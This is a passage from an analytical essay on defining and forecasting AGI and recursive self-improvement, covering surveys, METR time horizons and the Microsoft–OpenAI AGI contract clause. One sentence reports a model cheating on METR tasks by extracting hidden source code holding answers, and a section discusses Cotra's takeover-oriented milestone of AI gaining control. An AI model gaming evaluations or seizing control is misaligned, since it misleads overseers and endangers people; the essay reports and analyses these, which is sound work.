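Cunningham and colleagues then tested the condition on real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

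The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is not enough. The comparison is loose, partly because the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview.

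This conclusion is also sensitive to its assumptions. If AI really made the staff only twice as productive, the 9% figure drops to about 4% per point. But the paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that change alone, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. They acknowledge that the calculation is rough and list data that would improve it, such as how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, for which they found no public figures.

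Even a real acceleration might not bring AGI much closer, because the loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in work that is easy to check, such as optimizing code, and slower gains in messier work. A laboratory's AI could then improve itself very quickly and still fail most freelance projects. The acceleration could also be short. For example, if AI only improves a process that is already 50% efficient, it can at most double that efficiency.

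### Capability gained per dollar

A more direct approach is to measure how much a system improves for what it spends. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, calls this the self-improvement coefficient, κ (kappa). Over any period,

κ = (C₂ − C₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

where C is the system's capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and R is the total cost of the resources it has used. A system that rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while spending $3 million has a κ of 0.02 per million dollars. Because κ counts resources instead of days, a company can't raise it just by spending money faster.

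Chojecki also suggests comparing a system that revises itself with a frozen copy. In one example, a system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 after it adds a new search index. But the frozen copy's score also rises, from 0.78 to 0.80, so the revision gets credit for only 0.04 of the 0.06 gain. The comparison is a good safeguard and would work with almost any test.

κ has some familiar problems as a milestone. C is a weighted geometric mean of ten scores, so a single score of zero makes C zero, and somebody has to choose the weights. C also can't exceed 1, so κ has to shrink as a system nears the top of the scale, however good the system is at improving itself.

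A positive κ also isn't evidence of recursion. Someone who learns ten French words a day is improving at French, but not at learning French. Chojecki has another measure for whether κ is rising, which is closer to what people usually mean by RSI. On Chojecki's scale, "Self-Improving AI" needs only a week of positive κ in one domain, plus some conditions on autonomy and reliability. It ranks two levels below "Full AGI", whereas people who call RSI the milestone after AGI put them in the opposite order.

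So far κ is mainly a proposal. Chojecki illustrated the scale with synthetic experiments, and the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published don't include κ.

### The parts that people still do

AI can already do a lot of research by trial and error if it has a good test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed this with ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and get back a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The evaluator rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable. It also checked whether the improvement carried over to a hidden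 benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for.

The improvement carried over for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150. But giving new agents the human ideas as a starting point didn't help, which suggests that they didn't need people to tell them what to try.

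The agents needed people to choose the tests. When they optimized for a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalize. Self-editing programs depend on outside tests in much the same way.

Much research has no such test, and someone has to judge in advance whether an idea deserves months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time.

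The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so it isn't clear that any of the models can do this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger sample. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature as of 2025, which were then compared with the research people published in 2026. The models chose similar problems and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This comparison could be unfair to the models, since a brilliant idea that no human had would count as a miss. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also judged the AI proposals less likely to succeed, and the ideas that no human paper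 shared did worst.

Anthropic's own evidence favors the models mainly in cases where the human researcher had chosen badly. The company selected 129 moments because a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments where the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

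Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. I think this is right when experiments are cheap. An agent that can make 150 half-hour attempts doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. But nobody can afford 150 attempts at a full-scale training run, so somebody has to judge which runs are worth trying. Anthropic also suggests that AI may acquire research taste, just as it acquired the ability to explain jokes. That may well happen, and tests like TASTE should be able to detect it.

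### A version that a system could fail

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can probably be made into a testable milestone, but people would have to stop using one term for both autonomy and acceleration. An AI could do all the research by itself while each generation improved less than the one before, or people could still choose the goals while AI sped up progress more with every generation. If a company announced "RSI" in either case, many people would assume it had achieved both.

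*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has the clearest criterion for the recursive part of recursive self-improvement (RSI). A system makes a "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build is better at finding the next improvement, meaning that it can find a similar one with less work or a bigger one with the same resources. To count as RSI, these gains have to continue from one system to the next. Suppose one system needs 1,000 hours of computing time to make a training program 10% more efficient. If its successor needs 800 hours for a further 10% and the next system needs 640, the gains are continuing. If the third system instead needs 900 hours, either it is worse at research or the remaining improvements are harder to find. Testers could find out which by giving the second system the same problem as the third.

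A laboratory that wanted to claim autonomous RSI could commit in advance to a test like this:

- A system designs and trains its successor on a fixed budget, and the process repeats for three generations.
- No person chooses the experiments or decides which changes to keep, and the laboratory publishes a log of everything that people did do.
- Each new system needs at least 10% less computing time than a frozen copy of its predecessor to make the same improvement.
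- Outsiders choose the tasks and do the scoring, and the systems can't see or change either.

To test acceleration alone, you could drop the second condition and keep the amount of human help constant. Three generations and 10% are arbitrary, but people can object to them before the results come in. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the system is intelligent, so passing it wouldn't show that the system was AGI or superintelligent. It might still be very bad at other tasks, such as preparing tax returns.

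Without details like these, people can argue about RSI just as they have argued about AGI. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. An AI that trained a slightly worse version of itself would arguably meet that description.

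## What changing definitions do to forecasts

Nobody can score Clark's 60% estimate without deciding whether a slightly worse successor counts. AGI forecasts have the same problem on a larger scale, because rewording the definition can move the predicted date by decades.

### One ability, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work, such as jury service, that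 specifically calls for a human.

| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap also appeared in the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the forecast was a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

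Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The word "occupations" may also have made them think more of physical work, or they may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

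That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the think tank RAND, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which the survey question ruled out. At one point it also attaches the survey's 2047 date to a much easier definition from a different survey, doing most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it, so the mistake apparently got through both drafting and checking.

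Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Half the researchers estimated the chance of reaching a milestone within a set number of years, and the rest estimated the year by which that chance would reach a set level. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away by the first method and 17 by the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

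The 2023 wave was still the latest large survey when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. The closest thing to an update is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports forecasts from April and May 2026 by a smaller panel using a different definition. Under that definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050.

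The condition "if that happens" shifts the forecast by several years. Given the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the chance of AGI is only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" would still be a misleading headline.

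### Writing down what would count

Forecasting websites need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, asks for a single system that can

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
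- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Language models passed 90% on the original Winograd schemas in 2019, and SAT mathematics is easy for systems that solve research problems. But a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so on a strict reading today's best models fail the SAT condition. That condition made sense when researchers usually trained a separate system for each test. It now excludes models because of how companies train them, even if they have the ability being tested. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so people disagree about whether the five-minute Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed was the right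 type. Astra learns the unfamiliar ARC games quickly, but those games wait for the player to move, so its results may not carry over to *Montezuma's Revenge*, which runs in real time.

The harder question, on "general AI", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The exam and the programming problems look dated now that models complete software projects that take people days, but the Turing test and the car assembly are still demanding.

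According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think criteria like Metaculus's tend to make forecasts too early, because meeting narrow criteria is easier than achieving AGI in the broad sense. That is plausible for Metaculus's weaker question. An AI could meet all four of its criteria and still fail most freelance projects, and few people would call that AI general.

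A list of conditions can also make a forecast too late. If each of four conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four is 41% (0.8⁴). An AI that could do every desk job would still not satisfy the harder question until it could use robot hands to assemble a model car.

The alternative is to let people decide when the time comes. The expert panel combines both approaches, using a numerical definition but letting a majority of panelists decide whether a system meets it. Panelists can use common sense about cases nobody foresaw, but they could also split over a future model as people split over Astra. Forecasters have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the technology.

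### Time horizons

One popular measure, the time horizon, avoids the word "AGI". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model about six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

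GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Huxiu reported time horizons for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. It describes these as the time the model can work independently, which METR warns is a misreading of the measure. The figures also don't match METR's results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update puts Astra at about a human work week. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, already had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Huxiu's numbers may describe a different set of tasks, so they are a poor guide to how Astra compares with other models.

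These figures still show how much reliability matters. The 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability is about 10.3 times as long as the 70-minute horizon at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months at every level of reliability, a model that can do 12-hour tasks 80% of the time should arrive about 13 months after one that can do them half the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which is 2.5 doublings, or about 10 months, behind its 50% horizon.

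Extending the same curve to stricter standards gives these results:

| Required reliability | Horizon | Extra wait for 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | none |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 13 months |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 29 months |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 45 months |

The last two rows only illustrate the arithmetic. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But "AI that can do a day and a half of skilled work" could mean something that exists now or something years away, depending on how often it is allowed to fail.

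The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis handled uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is about 1.2 doublings, so a forecast could be off by nearly five months even if the trend is right.

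Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Cheating also complicates the estimates. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

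Perhaps the biggest problem is that METR's original tasks all had clear answers that a computer could check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so performance on real work could take longer to catch up.

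METR has started to test models on tasks that require judgment. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the task of designing a new AI evaluation. METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a definition of AGI requires good judgment, a trend in checkable tasks is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

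### Why a forecast moves

Someone might change their forecast of AGI because they have new evidence about AI, a new definition of AGI, or a different view of what a test shows. These reasons are easy to confuse because other people see only a new date.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, changed a forecast because of new evidence, without changing what she was forecasting. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low.

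Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years later.

A forecast can also move because the measure has changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. This revision cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Anyone waiting for five more doublings would have moved their date forward by nearly six months, although no model had improved. The choice between measures has a similar effect. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) notes that Astra was clearly ahead of every other model on Epoch AI's index but only tied with GPT-5.6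 Sol on the one from Artificial Analysis.

Differing beliefs about what tests show probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups seem to have disagreed less about what the scores would be than about what would follow from them. Similarly, the expert panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but AGI only around 2050, so these experts evidently don't think the first will quickly lead to the second.

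They may also have doubted the trend. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. At one doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, not four years.

François Chollet's forecast could have changed for more than one of these reasons. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra's results, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date. He had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, and it lasted just over five months. His definition of AGI apparently stayed the same, so new evidence seems to be the main reason.

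But Astra's results also changed what the test appears to show. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Counting moves is therefore less useful for finding what AI still lacks than the foundation had hoped. That is a reason to think the test leaves out more of what AGI requires, which would make the forecast date for AGI later.

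To see how these effects combine, suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass a test in one year and AGI to take another four, making five in total. AI then passes the test in six months.

- If only the test was easier than expected, AGI is now 4.5 years from the original date (0.5 + 4).
- If all progress is twice as fast, it is 2.5 years (0.5 + 2).
- If progress is twice as fast but the test covered less than the forecaster thought, leaving six years of work at the old pace instead of four, it is 3.5 years (0.5 + 3).

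All three forecasts are earlier than the original, but they imply very different things about what comes next. If a forecaster publishes only the new date, readers have to guess which of the three they mean. Restating the old forecast under the new definition, or the new forecast under the old one, would help.

### Better targets

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has also proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead of AGI. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might happen by early 2031 and is more likely than not to happen by early 2036.

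The Marcus–Brundage tasks also aim to be concrete, but Cotra's milestone has the advantage of being tied to a specific concern, which is whether AI could take over the world. A hostile AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. The milestone also reveals disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Cotra suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find her forecast absurd.

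One objection is that the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power station long before anyone lets it. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. The milestone is also hard to check in borderline cases, since nobody will remove the people to find out. She expects a period when robots do most of the work, a few people remain, and no one is sure whether the system could manage without them. Cotra also warns that waiting for the milestone before taking precautions could be too late, because AI might gain control while it still depended on people for physical work.

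Sarma and colleagues suggest making separate forecasts for when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could then both be right. This would clear up a lot of confusion, but Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions even with the same data and definition.

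They also recommend that governments choose observable triggers for rethinking their plans instead of trying to find the right date. One example is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. This is sensible, but the trigger also needs to specify how reliably the AI must complete them. If Astra can do a week's work at 50% reliability and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model should reach two weeks by about March 2027. A government that required 80% reliability might have to wait another year.

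### Forecasting a system that redesigns itself

All of these trends come from years when people did most of the work of improving AI. That may be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways.

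If AI's contribution keeps growing, doublings should come faster, unless new ideas get harder to find at the same rate. Small differences add up. Going from a 40-hour horizon to one of 2,560 hours, somewhat more than a working year, takes six doublings:

| How the doubling time changes | First two doublings | All six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter each time | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| stays at 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 22 months |
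| 10% longer each time | 7.6 months | 28 months |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than a month apart, which is far too little to detect with measurements this noisy. By the sixth, they are 11 months apart. So a forecaster whose trend fits all the data so far might still not know whether the process is speeding up or slowing down.

Self-redesign could also change how the trend relates to AGI. If an AI improves mainly at what its evaluator can check, its horizon on software tasks might rise quickly while its judgment barely improves, and a date for AGI based on the past relationship between the two would be too early. The date for Cotra's milestone could also be wrong because that milestone depends on physical infrastructure, such as power stations, which better code alone doesn't build.

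One partial solution is to make forecasts conditional, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for other purposes. A forecaster could give one date assuming AI's share of AI research stays constant, and another assuming it doubles every year until people do almost none of the research. If the two dates are close, the choice of assumption matters little, but if they are ten years apart, a single median would hide how much the forecast depends on it.

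## The contract that depended on declaring AGI

Under the terms of the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI began in 2019, Microsoft stood to lose its access to OpenAI's technology if AGI was declared. The two companies rewrote the terms as AGI came to seem less remote.

| Terms | Who decided | Standard | Effect of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | better than people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI |
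| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's board | also able to earn early investors about $100 billion | much the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | unpublished | Microsoft loses exclusivity and its share of revenue, but keeps a license until 2032 |
| April 2026 | nobody | none | none on the payments or the license |

### An easy promise

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything, and that the point of licensing was to pay for building AGI. According to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarized, the exclusion was meant to prevent commercial use of such a powerful technology.

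The announcement described an AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, set a different standard. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the definition in OpenAI's charter but changed "systems" to "system". A collection of specialized programs, one for each job, would therefore not have counted. The phrase "most economically valuable work" was still vague, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide what it meant. The board had six members when VentureBeat reported on this role.

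The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Company emails that GeekWire found in court filings fit this account. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled seeing no immediate breakthrough in AGI on a visit to OpenAI. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the real money to come from OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

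A more precise clause might have been worse. If the lawyers had chosen a concrete test in July 2019, a score of 90% on the Winograd schemas would have been a reasonable choice. A language model built outside OpenAI reached that score in November, and OpenAI could probably have matched it soon afterward. Microsoft might then have lost its rights years before ChatGPT existed.

### A definition in dollars

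In 2023 the companies agreed on a further standard, which they didn't publish. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

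The figure makes more sense as protection for Microsoft's investment than as a measure of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return. Under the profit standard, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology only once OpenAI could pay what it owed.

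That target was also due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, according to California Insider. Four 20% increases would raise it from $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed what investors were owed, as the reported wording implies, it would have roughly doubled in four years.

The profit standard also undermined the exclusion's original purpose. OpenAI had wanted to keep AGI out of commercial use, but the exclusion now applied only once its technology could make $100 billion commercially.

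The profit-based definition was still vague because of the word "ability". If it meant that OpenAI had to earn the profits first, the AGI clause would hardly have mattered. OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so even at $20 billion a year from then on, it would have needed until the end of 2033, and Microsoft's access to the technology was due to run out in 2030 anyway. But "ability" could also mean a convincing forecast of future profits, in which case a company that had never made a profit could claim to qualify.

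### Why the vagueness became expensive

Both companies treated the question as still open in 2025. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Sam Altman thought OpenAI could soon declare AGI and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was skeptical. Their standards were far apart. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Nadella's benchmark for success was a world economy growing by 10%, while Altman said on a podcast late that year that "we built AGI". Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, since OpenAI alone could decide until October 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

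In 2019 the definition's vagueness did no harm because AGI was still far off, like the cloud Toner describes. By 2025, whether AGI had been reached could depend on how one read "most economically valuable work," and OpenAI had the right to choose the reading.

The stakes had also grown. Suppose that in 2019 Microsoft saw a 1% chance of losing its $1 billion investment because of a disputed declaration. The expected loss was $10 million, which may not have been worth a long argument over wording. By 2025, OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which passed $20 billion that year. Five more years of payments at that level, about $4 billion a year, would total $20 billion, so a 10% chance of losing them would be an expected loss of $2 billion, 200 times as much.

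Microsoft supplied 85% of the money from OpenAI's limited partners in 2019, which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure. OpenAI needed to restructure its for-profit arm by the end of 2025 to receive funding from a group led by SoftBank. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* says that Microsoft withheld its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed.

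### The expert panel

The agreement of October 28, 2025 kept the clause but weakened it. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) set out what would then happen:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Those rights would stop being exclusive once AGI arrived.
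- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft gained the most on technology. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified in May 2026 that the original agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything OpenAI built after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI independently. OpenAI got its restructuring and kept the chance to end the revenue payments early, which would save it at least $4 billion a year. Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would in effect have recovered roughly $1.1 billion of that through its shares, leaving it about $2.9 billion a year worse off.

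The decision went to a panel that had no public standard to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for naming no members and publishing no criteria. It also pointed out that both chief executives had recently dismissed the concept. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had called claiming the milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

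On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, including up to $50 billion from Microsoft's rival Amazon. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they still didn't say what the definition was.

Altman said in an interview that morning, published as CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), that because AGI now seemed "like a near term thing", OpenAI was not making new deals that would stop when it arrived.

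Amazon's deal may have used AGI to start payments instead of stopping them. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had reported two days earlier that $35 billion of the money might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said only that it depended on "certain milestones". Using AGI this way would be consistent with Altman's remark. The condition would also be less likely to cause a dispute, since OpenAI could meet it by pursuing a listing, which is much easier to verify than AGI.

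### Fixed dates

Two months after the joint statement, on April 27, the companies replaced the AGI trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

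Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. They are clearly right about the payments, but the announcement didn't mention the expert panel or the research methods, so a small part of the old arrangement may survive.

OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. In exchange, Microsoft agreed to limit the total and give up its exclusivity, leaving OpenAI free to sell its products through any cloud provider.

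### Profit, a panel or a date

Insurers have had similar trouble with vague triggers. The Reuters column on the AGI clause compares it with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what a bond covered. Many such bonds now use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. These triggers are clearer, but a storm can destroy a city without reaching the required speed at the chosen weather station.

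A profit threshold is also a poor test of whether a machine can do most human work, although it was a reasonable test of whether Microsoft had got its money back. Accountants can check profits, but profits depend on prices, competition and costs as well as on what the technology can do. A narrow program could make $100 billion from advertising, while a general one might make nothing if a competitor gave away something equally good.

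A neutral judge can use common sense about cases that nobody foresaw, and has less reason than OpenAI to favor a particular answer. Drug companies rely on such a judge when a payment depends on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But the agency has established standards, and it would review the drug even if no payment depended on it. The AGI panel would have had to apply a disputed concept, and its verdict might have depended on who was on it. If 40% of qualified experts thought a model was AGI, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a majority in favor about 32% of the time. The companies would therefore have had good reason to argue about who sat on the panel instead of how to define AGI.

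A fixed date avoids both problems because no one can dispute when 2030 ends, but it has no connection to AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027, Microsoft will have about five years of rights to the technology that the 2019 contract was meant to withhold from it. Microsoft's license will expire long before AGI if AGI takes until 2040, even though OpenAI will still have only the "pre-AGI" technology it was originally willing to share. Neither outcome need bother two companies that mainly want to plan their budgets, but the change matters more to anyone who thought the original exclusion was a good idea, because nothing in the published terms replaces it.

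A date would also still work if OpenAI's systems began to redesign themselves. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft had a claim to technology from before AGI but not after it, so the companies would have had to work out which version was the first to count as AGI.

### The AGI era begins after the clause ends

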